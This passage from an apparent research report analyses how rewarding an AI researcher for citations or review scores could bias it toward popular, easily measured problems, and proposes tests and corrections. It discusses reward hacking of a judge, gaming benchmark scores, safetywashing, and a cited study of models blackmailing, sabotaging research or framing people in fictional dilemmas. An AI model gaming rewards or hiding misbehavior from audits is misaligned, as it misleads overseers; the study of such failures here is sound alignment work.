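Training subtracts the group's average win rate of 0.5 from each idea's win rate and divides by the standard deviation. If win rates depended only on topic, this would give +1 for interpretability and −1 for agent foundations. But chance also affects individual comparisons, which spreads the win rates out. If each comparison is an independent weighted coin toss, the standard deviation is about 0.21, and the average training signal is about +0.5 for interpretability and −0.5 for agent foundations. If the judge ranked all eight ideas without contradicting itself, the win rates would spread further and the average signal would shrink to about ±0.35.

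Suppose each update multiplies the generator's chance of producing each kind of idea by e^(0.1 × signal), using that idea's signal, then rescales the two chances to add up to 100%. With signals of ±0.5, the odds in favor of interpretability rise by about 10.5% per update.

| Updates | Interpretability | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 27% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% |
| 30 | 95% | 5% |

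The step size is invented, so the speed means little, but the direction follows from the judge's preference. The pressure doesn't weaken as the mix changes, because the expected gap between the two kinds' win rates stays at 0.23 in any group that contains at least one idea of each. A much milder preference would produce the same shift more slowly. If the judge favored interpretability in only 55% of mixed pairs, the signal would be about ±0.15, and the generator would need about 100 updates to reach 95%.

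Two things could slow the shift. First, groups with both kinds of idea would become rarer. If 95% of ideas were of the other kind, about two thirds of groups would contain no agent foundations idea, so the judge couldn't compare the two kinds in those groups. The generator would also rarely have the chance to earn a reward for a good agent foundations idea. Second, training penalizes the generator for drifting from the original model. This would probably do little to preserve the mix, because Tong and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.001 when they trained the generator, compared with 0.03 for the judge.

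In this example, nobody checks whether any of the ideas would help with alignment, so the generator would move away from the agent foundations ideas just as fast if they were the more useful ones.

### Grading the likely lessons

A recognition reward could teach several lessons of this kind. The table shows how strong the evidence is for each. Strong evidence would have to come from an AI researcher trained on recognition, and none of the lessons has it. Moderate evidence means data from a reward model, or from how recognition works, directly support the lesson. Weak evidence means the lesson is plausible but the data are missing or conflicting.

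| Likely lesson | Reward from citations | Reward from review scores |
|---|---|---|
| Choose popular problems | Moderate | Weak |
| Report automatic scores | Moderate | Moderate |
| Prefer results that also raise capability | Weak | Weak |
| Avoid slow conceptual work | Moderate | Weak |
| Avoid refutations | Weak | Weak |

### Choosing popular problems

The judge's written reasoning gives the most direct evidence. In one pair of papers from 2025, it had to choose between a report on Kimi k1.5, a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and a formal treatment of a logic for learning systems, with computer-checked proofs. It correctly chose the first, describing the second as rigorous and valuable but too specialized to attract many citations. Tong and colleagues present this as a success, and it was a successful prediction, but the same judgment used as a reward would teach a generator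 to avoid specialized formal work.

The three language models that evaluated the generator's proposals gave similar reasons. For a starting paper on financial reasoning, the untrained generator proposed a system that notices when financial data are incomplete and asks for what is missing, with a penalty for speculative answers. The trained generator proposed a system that adapts to live market data. All three evaluators chose the second, and GLM-5 cited its "alignment with current research trends". One example can't show how often this happens, but anyone with the 4,000 starting papers could check by comparing the topics of proposals generated before and after training.

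A reward based on review scores might teach something different. Xu and colleagues found that a paper's topic had little effect on ICLR's decisions once they accounted for its scores, and that emerging topics did better than average. A system trained on these decisions might learn to choose emerging topics over established ones. That could favor parts of safety research while they are new, but it wouldn't help a problem that has been neglected for years.

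Even if the developer assigns the problem, the AI researcher can choose a method because it is popular. When told to study deception, it could use interpretability because that work is widely cited, even though a theoretical analysis or a study with people might answer the question better.

### Reporting automatic scores

Almost 94% of the accepted safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count report a score that a program can compute. This doesn't prove that scores help a paper get accepted, because rejected papers may report them just as often. But NeurIPS's review form ties most of its overall ratings to the strength of a paper's evaluation, and Hoepner and colleagues found that phrases reporting impressive results raised a model's citation predictions. An AI researcher rewarded for acceptance or citations would have good reason to report a large improvement in the abstract.

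The score may improve without the problem getting better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue their goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, and the rate of misbehavior fell from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

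Yet training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. The team got a similar score on the dilemmas by training on a different dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faces an ethical problem and the assistant gives advice. The model trained on this smaller dataset also did best overall on an older version of the company's alignment audit.

Suppose an AI researcher wrote a paper on each method and reported only the result on the dilemmas. The two abstracts would look equally impressive, and a judge that reads only abstracts couldn't tell which method had made the model safer in general. Kutasov and colleagues add that training on cases like those in the test is risky because it makes remaining misbehavior harder to detect. A reward for low scores on known tests could therefore leave developers knowing less about their models than before.

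Some scores don't even require a method that works. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often it is right when it calls a record unsafe. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets:

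F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

In R-Judge π is 0.527, so a model that flags every record as unsafe gets an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records and scored only 0.702. An AI researcher that wanted a high F1 could get most of the way to one by training a model to flag every record.

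Automatic scores can also guide good research if people choose them carefully. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave teams of agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each problem, an agent had to improve a small model on three to five benchmarks at once. Its score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

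share = (new score − original score) ÷ (best possible score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another scored zero. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten problems, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. Teaching an AI researcher to report automatic scores does the most damage when a score on one familiar benchmark is enough to earn recognition. If reviewers insist on unfamiliar tests, a reward trained on their decisions might teach the researcher to run them.

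### Preferring results that also raise capability

Safety results that also make models more useful, as RLHF did, have more potential readers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found that 39% of leading companies' safety papers were about improving human feedback, the largest share of any area. This fits the idea that companies prefer safety work with commercial uses, but they may also have thought human feedback was the most urgent area.

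A measurement problem could strengthen this preference. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply more capable. They gave each model a capability score, using the weighted combination of 12 knowledge and reasoning tests that best captured the differences between models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores always meaning safer. A correlation of 100% would mean that both scores put the models in the same order.

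| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
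| Sycophancy | Not repeating a user's mistaken opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By this measure, the first four benchmarks are hard to distinguish from tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. An AI researcher free to choose its benchmark could safetywash by making a model more capable and reporting its score on ETHICS.

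The choice of formula can have the same effect. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, was 95.5% correlated with accuracy across language models. Another, the root mean squared calibration error, was only 20.1% correlated. The Brier score can be useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, but a researcher who used it to compare different models would mostly be measuring accuracy.

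These correlations come from models available in 2024, and later results are mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency toward dangerous behavior, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general quality. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that agents better at following instructions were generally safer in long computer tasks, though its measure excludes runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which is about human rights in everyday life, found almost no safety benefit from greater capability. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 and lowered the average safety score by 0.09.

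Wang and colleagues show that how closely a safety benchmark tracks general knowledge can depend on which score is used. On R-Judge, the rank correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.76 for F1 but 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model correctly cleared. They also found that models with more knowledge were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a reason to expect such results. A more capable model may be able to help design a weapon when a weaker one can't, so the same ability can make a model both more useful and more dangerous.

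The prediction about capability therefore depends on which benchmarks earn recognition. If reviewers and readers treat all benchmarks alike, an AI researcher will do best with those on which a more capable model automatically looks safer. The evidence is weak because it concerns benchmarks, not recognition. A direct test would compare acceptance and citation rates for safety papers that raise capability with the rates for otherwise similar papers that don't. Correlations across models also can't show what a particular training method does to one model.

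### Avoiding slow conceptual work and refutations

A citation reward is biased against work that takes years to become widely cited. Suppose a conceptual paper receives three citations in its first two years and 300 over the next eight, while a benchmark paper receives 40 quickly and then almost none. Anyone who builds the training pairs after two years will label the benchmark paper as better. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations can miss papers with a delayed effect, and suggest modelling how citations grow over time. Their training set includes older papers with long citation records, so the bias should be strongest for recent subjects, which include much of alignment research.

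The judge treats theory differently depending on the question. When asked which of two ICLR submissions would be better received at the conference, it gave theoretical depth and formal analysis as reasons to prefer the paper on neural networks. In the pair with Kimi k1.5, it treated formal work as a niche subject. Given the first comparison and ICLR's high acceptance rate for learning theory, a reward based on review scores may somewhat favor theorems. There is less reason to expect this for an argument or a new definition, since few accepted safety papers rest on either alone.

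If a developer gave an AI researcher a fixed computing budget to carry out projects and rewarded it for everything it produced, the reward would also favor projects that need less computing. If a conceptual project takes five times as much computing as a benchmark project, and both lead to equally well-received papers, benchmark projects earn five times as much reward for the same computing. This pressure doesn't apply to Tong and colleagues' generator, because it writes only titles and abstracts.

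The evidence is mixed on whether the reward would discourage refutations. Liu and colleagues found that language models writing citing sentences disputed earlier work less often than human authors did. A researcher that wants citations may also choose to extend a popular method rather than show that it fails, because other users of the method will want the extension. But an attack that breaks a model's defenses is a kind of refutation, and attacks are a large part of accepted safety research. The paper on jailbreaking models in twenty queries had over 1,000 citations even though ICLR had rejected it.

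The reward would more likely teach the researcher to prefer refutations that come with a dramatic number. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time fits the usual format of a paper. It may be just as valuable to show that a respected argument depends on a false assumption, or that a promising result disappears in a careful replication, but these findings are harder to advertise in an abstract. This is mostly a guess, since nobody seems to have compared how these kinds of refutation fare in review or citations.

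### The case for following recognition

Conferences can quickly start to recognize work on new problems, as the rise in safety's share of accepted papers since 2023 shows. If developers had kept a reward up to date with this change, an AI researcher trained on it might have joined the growing field sooner than many people did.

Problems may also be popular for good reasons. Researchers tend to work where they can make progress and to cite methods that help them. Interpretability could attract more papers than agent foundations because it has produced more that others can use. In the worked example, if independent experts also preferred the interpretability idea in 70% of mixed pairs, the shift toward interpretability would be an improvement. The reward would be the same whether or not experts shared that preference, so only a separate judgment of the ideas' value could show whether the shift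 was an improvement.

Chen and colleagues' experiment gives this argument some support. They chose widely studied problems that already had public benchmarks, and the agents still found methods that made models safer on unfamiliar tests. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the researchers' best. The agents had an advantage, since they tried roughly 150 methods for each problem and the researchers could not revise their ideas. Even so, an AI researcher that worked only on popular, measurable problems could do a great deal of good.

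But the same experiment shows that such a researcher would neglect problems whose results are hard to measure. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems with measurable results, and contrasted them with harder ones such as supervising AI on work people can't check and getting a model's answers to reflect what it has learned. Somebody has to work on those harder problems before they have benchmarks. Some people do so despite the lack of recognition, because they have other motives or sources of funding. Thousands of copies of one AI system, all trained on the same reward, would vary much less.

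Updating the reward would not fully solve this, because the reward would still lag behind the field. If AI systems came to write a large share of the papers, their choices would also affect which topics looked popular in the next round of training. A topic they abandoned would have few papers and citations, so the next reward model would rate it even lower.

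## Testing and correcting the reward before use

A recognition reward could teach an AI researcher to chase popular problems, and a developer can check for that fault before training anything on the reward. The four tests below are ordered from least to most effort. The first needs only published papers and their citation counts, so it can rule out a poor judge before any expert spends time on it.

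### Comparing papers on one narrow problem

A judge that has learned only which topics are popular will do well on pairs of papers from different topics and no better than chance on pairs from the same topic. To test for this, a developer can pair papers on the same narrow problem from the same year, then measure the judge's accuracy before and after it trains on citations. If its accuracy on these pairs doesn't improve, the judge has mostly learned to recognize popular topics.

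Tong and colleagues ran two tests of this kind. The first used 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer science professor, the same three months and the same narrow subject category. The more-cited paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 12 more. The second test used 245 pairs from the same category and year with similar titles and abstracts. To measure similarity, they used a model that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings, and kept pairs that scored at least 0.70 out of a maximum of 1. Training on citations raised accuracy in both tests, by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points depending on the test and the size of the judge.

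The topic test is the more convincing of the two because Tong and colleagues drew its papers from a pool they had kept out of training. They don't mention doing this for the professors' papers, which date from 2015 to 2024, so the judge may have trained on some of them. A gain of at least 8.3 points on 245 pairs means at least 20 more correct answers, which is unlikely to be luck.

Still, better accuracy within a topic doesn't remove a preference between topics. Suppose the judge scores each idea like this:

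score = quality + topic bonus

Two ideas on the same topic get the same bonus, so the bonus can't affect which one wins. Suppose two agent foundations ideas have qualities of 8 and 5, two interpretability ideas have qualities of 6 and 3, and the judge adds 4 points for interpretability. The agent foundations ideas then score 8 and 5, and the interpretability ideas score 10 and 7. The judge ranks both same-topic pairs correctly but gets two of the four mixed pairs wrong. It places the interpretability idea of quality 6 above the agent foundations idea of quality 8, and the interpretability idea of quality 3 above the agent foundations idea of quality 5. Even with a bonus of 40, it would rank every same-topic pair correctly.

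The 245 pairs also cover all of science. If about a quarter are from computer science, as in the main test, that leaves roughly 60 pairs, few if any of them about alignment. A developer would want at least 200 pairs from alignment research alone, enough to measure an accuracy of around 80% to within six points. Tong and colleagues required a lead of at least 32 citations for their topic pairs, which would exclude most papers on small problems. A better method would be to rank each paper against others on the same problem, then pair high-ranked papers with low-ranked ones. The developer should also report results for conceptual papers separately, since a judge could be accurate on benchmark papers and no better than chance on the rest.

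### Changing the problem and keeping the quality

To measure the topic bonus, a developer needs pairs of equally good ideas on different problems. A judge with no preference between the problems should pick each one about half the time, so a rate clearly above or below half would suggest that the judge favors one problem.

This test needs many pairs. In the earlier worked example, a judge that favored interpretability in just 55% of mixed pairs pushed the generator to 95% interpretability after about 100 updates. A test with 100 pairs has a margin of error of ten points and would probably miss a preference that small. Detecting it four times out of five takes nearly 800 pairs.

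Finding ideas of equal quality is harder. One way is to rewrite a single proposal so that only the problem changes. A plan to test whether an AI monitor notices sabotage could become a plan to test whether an AI judge notices a dishonest argument in a debate, with the same number of experiments and equally confident claims. This will rarely work for theorems, and alignment experts would have to confirm that the two versions are equally valuable, because a method that suits one problem may be useless for another.

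A developer could also test the judge on existing proposals matched by score. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine learning proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions, each labelled with its reviewers' scores for soundness. The developer could pair equally sound proposals on different problems and see which ones the judge prefers. But a sound study of a trivial question can score as well as a sound study of an important one, so a preference for one problem might reflect either bias or the problem's greater importance. Only experts' ratings of the proposals' overall value could separate the two explanations.

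### Looking for work that became influential late

To test whether the judge favors early recognition, a developer can collect conceptual papers that had few citations after two years and many after eight or ten. The developer then pairs each with a paper from the same time and subject that had more citations after two years but fewer later. If the judge usually picks the paper with the early lead, it will discourage work that takes years to be recognized.

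The sample should also include conceptual papers that never became influential. Without them, a judge that gave all conceptual work high scores would pass. A good judge has to score the late successes above both the early favorites and the conceptual papers that stayed obscure.

Hindsight is the main obstacle, as it was for ReviewGuard. A model may recognize a famous paper's idea even if the abstract is reworded. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a system to predict which proposals researchers would prefer. They removed results, citations and later literature from the system's test inputs, but acknowledge that they could not control what its underlying model had already learned. To be safe, a developer would need a model whose training data end before the paper became well known. For a paper from 2019,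 that model would be old and much weaker.

There may also be few suitable papers. With 30 pairs, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so the test would reveal only a severe bias, and passing it would be weak evidence that the judge is patient.

### Asking alignment experts

The most direct test is to compare the judge with alignment researchers who can't see citations. New proposals suit this well because nobody has cited them yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Experienced researchers agree with its answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best language model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most others did no better than chance.

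Baig and colleagues started with 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in response to 45 research questions. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in safety. Four of them rated the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings. The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and gave ratings at least two points apart.

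Without this filtering, the researchers barely agreed. A researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the others 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterward. Agreement among strongly confident preferences rose from 59% to 68%, but these were fewer than a fifth of the total. The benchmark therefore covers the clearer cases, and an expert's opinion of a typical pair is a much noisier standard.

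Baig and colleagues attribute 32% of the disagreement to misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work, which careful discussion can fix. They attribute another 44% to different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or to different views about how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. More discussion may never settle these differences, and averaging the ratings would hide them.

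A developer could run a judge on the same 92 pairs before and after training it on citations; Baig and colleagues did not test a judge trained this way. If the judge's agreement with the experts fell, it would be learning something from the citation data that safety researchers reject. The fall would have to be large, because a change of several points on 92 pairs could be chance. All the proposals are for empirical work, so conceptual research would need a separate test. That test could start from a dataset that Baig and colleagues mention, a set of conceptual arguments with expert ratings by Cooper and colleagues (2026).

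Collecting researchers' ratings is practical for a test but not for training. Each researcher assigned to a group of five questions spent 90 minutes rating and an hour in discussion. For 45 questions with four researchers each, that comes to 90 hours, or about one hour for each pair in the benchmark. At that rate, one person working full time would need more than 300 years to rate the 720,341 pairs that Tong and colleagues built from citations.

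A judge can also agree with experts on existing proposals and still be a bad reward, because training will push the generator toward proposals that the judge overrates. A developer should therefore train a small generator for a short time and have experts compare its proposals from before training, halfway through and at the end, without knowing which are which. If the judge's scores keep rising while the experts' preference for the newer proposals stalls or reverses, the generator is learning to exploit the judge's errors.

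### Four corrections and their costs

A developer whose judge fails one of these tests could change how the reward uses it, or replace it.

| Correction | Bias it reduces | Bias that remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank ideas only within a problem | Drift toward popular problems | Preference for popular methods | The reward can't help choose a problem |
| Fix each problem's share of effort | Neglect of unpopular problems | Poor ranking within each problem | People may choose the shares badly |
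| Score against written criteria | Dependence on popularity | Bias of whoever applies the criteria | Expert time, or a well-tested AI judge |
| Learn from individual experts | Dependence on average opinion | Bias of the starting model | Repeated comparisons from each expert |

**Ranking within a problem** removes the topic bonus because it compares each idea only with others on the same topic. In the worked example, the four interpretability ideas would be ranked against each other, and so would the four on agent foundations. The average reward would be one half for both topics, so the reward would no longer favor interpretability. Kale and colleagues did something similar by having their generator write several ideas for one fixed goal.

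If the generator labels its own ideas by research area, it can label an interpretability idea as agent foundations so that it faces weaker competition. Broad labels let the judge favor popular problems within each category, while narrow labels leave it few papers to learn from. Ranking ideas within one problem also can't show when that problem has run out of good ideas, because one idea always ranks first.

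**Fixing the shares** means that people decide how much of the AI researcher's effort goes to each problem, regardless of how the reward model scores them. They should set the shares by computing time rather than by number of projects, because if a conceptual project takes five times as much computing time as a benchmark project, equal numbers of each would give conceptual work 83% of the budget. Reserving a share for unlisted problems would also be sensible, since a new problem won't have a category.

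The people who set the shares may also follow fashion, and they would lose any information recognition gives about which problems are tractable. But anyone can see and dispute a published share, while a topic bonus inside a reward model may go unnoticed for years. This correction also works well with ranking ideas within each problem. People would decide how much work each problem gets, and the judge would only have to choose between ideas for the same problem, an ability that Tong and colleagues' topic test supports.

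A developer could base the reward on written criteria for the qualities it wants, instead of on popularity. The Alignment Journal's standard for correctness requires authors to give a caveat as much prominence as it deserves, in the abstract if necessary. A reward based on that rule would discourage the inflated abstracts that a citation reward encourages. The journal's standard for value only requires a paper to be the best thing for some alignment researchers to read now, so papers on small topics don't start at a disadvantage.

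A person or an AI judge still has to apply the criteria. ICLR's organizers, explaining their 2027 submission policies, describe correctness as mostly objective, though sometimes very laborious to check, and significance as "entirely subjective". An AI judge may also ignore its instructions. In their rubric, Baig and colleagues instructed their models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question. When two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that the question had still driven 42% of their predictions.

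Criteria can also favor certain topics. The journal especially welcomes work that connects alignment with fields such as agent foundations, learning theory and moral philosophy, and says its editors' expertise influences this list. Since it also commonly rejects benchmark papers, an AI researcher trained to meet its criteria might neglect useful experiments as much as one trained on citations neglects theory. The advantage is that the preference is written down, so a developer can change it.

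**Individual experts** offer a way to avoid average opinion. Most earlier work on research taste relies on some form of recognition. According to Fan and colleagues, "A measure of research taste" by Koltun and Hafner (2021) is based on citations, and Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on institutions' publication decisions in the social sciences. Fan and colleagues instead tried to predict the choices of particular researchers in quantum computing.

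Their system rates each proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. It then predicts a researcher's choice between proposals A and B from the differences:

preference for A = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + adjustments

Here x₁ to x₆ are A's ratings minus B's, and w₁ to w₆ are the weights this researcher gives the criteria. The adjustments are rules for particular circumstances. A positive total means the researcher should prefer A. Suppose A is 2 points more novel than B but 1 point less general, and they are otherwise equal. A researcher who gives both criteria a weight of 1 gets 2 − 1 = 1 and prefers A, but one who raises the weight on generality to 3 gets 2 − 3 = −1 and prefers B.

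The system starts with general weights learned from the preferences of a panel of language models, then adjusts them using 15 choices by each researcher. Fan and colleagues tested it on ten further choices by each of seven researchers. It scored 0.693, compared with 0.680 for the general weights alone. The score counts a pair only if the prediction is right in both orders, and it gives confident choices more weight. The improvement amounts to about one pair out of 70, so the experiment provides almost no evidence that 15 choices are enough to learn someone's taste.

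The starting model seemed to matter more. When Fan and colleagues replaced their general model with Tong and colleagues' citation-trained judge and changed nothing else, the score after personal adjustment was 0.644. They conclude that a few choices don't fully overwrite what the system began with. This is plausible, although the difference is only about three pairs and could also be luck. Fifteen answers from an alignment expert probably won't undo a preference that a judge learned from hundreds of thousands of citation pairs.

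A reward based on one expert would also copy that person's blind spots. Two of the researchers in Fan and colleagues' study made opposite choices on the same pairs of proposals. A developer could use such disagreement to preserve some of the variety that a single reward removes, by training different copies of the AI researcher on different experts. Somebody would have to choose the experts, and a group from one institution might vary very little.

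### When AI systems write many of the papers

A judge that passes these tests may not stay reliable, because AI is changing the records the judge learns from. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665. *Explaining the New Policies* had predicted between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more without new limits. The organizers write that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without their authors understanding the problems or why anyone studies them.

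STOC allows each author at most five submissions in 2027. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and every author must be human. Authors must disclose substantial use of AI and submit a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work, its context and what is new about it. Reviewers may use language models if the authors consent.

ICLR 2027 limits each author to 20 submissions, and to one if none of the paper's authors is qualified to review for the conference. The first limit will affect few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. The second matters more, because about a fifth of submissions in 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and conferences think such papers account for much of the recent growth. Those that reached full review were accepted about half as often as papers with an author on the program committee. ICLR's organizers admit that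 the rule gives qualified reviewers a reason to add their names to papers they didn't work on. Despite the limits, submissions to ICLR 2027 tripled from the previous year to 60,000, if STOC's figure is right.

Other conferences have introduced similar measures. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, allows each author at most 12 submissions in 2027, or three if the author has no accepted paper at AISTATS or one of the main ML conferences. In 2026, ICML treated all of an author's submissions as prior work for one another, to discourage people from splitting one result into many papers. In its position paper track that year, NeurIPS decided to reject 178 submissions, or 18.4%, under its rules on AI-generated text, and asked for evidence of substantial human work on another 123.

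These changes make several signals less reliable for a reward model. A competent paper used to be evidence that somebody thought its question was worth months of work, but an AI agent can now produce one in days. If submissions triple and the number of expert reviewers stays the same, each paper gets a third of the expert attention, and the scores become noisier or depend more on AI reviewers. Under the new rules, STOC's reviewers can see who wrote each paper, so a judge trained on their decisions might learn to favor subjects that famous researchers work on.

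Citation counts can change even faster. Suppose two topics each have 200 research groups, which together write 1,000 papers a year. Ten of the groups on the first topic then use AI agents to write 3,000 more papers on it. If the new papers cite earlier work at the usual rate, a typical paper on the first topic will get four times as many citations as one on the second, even though no additional group is interested in it. A developer could reduce this distortion by counting how many separate groups cite a paper, so that a group with 300 AI-written papers has no more influence than a group with one paper.

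The developer should also repeat the tests every year, using papers that appeared after the judge's training cutoff. Going back to older records would reduce the number of AI-written papers but make the reward reflect more outdated tastes.

A submission limit could even improve the reward itself by weakening the incentive to choose projects that need little computing. With 100 units of computing, an AI researcher could complete 100 benchmark projects at one unit each or 20 conceptual projects at five units each. If it could submit only five papers for scoring, it would have enough computing for five of either kind, and benchmark projects would no longer earn it more reward just because they need less computing. It could use the remaining computing to improve those five papers.
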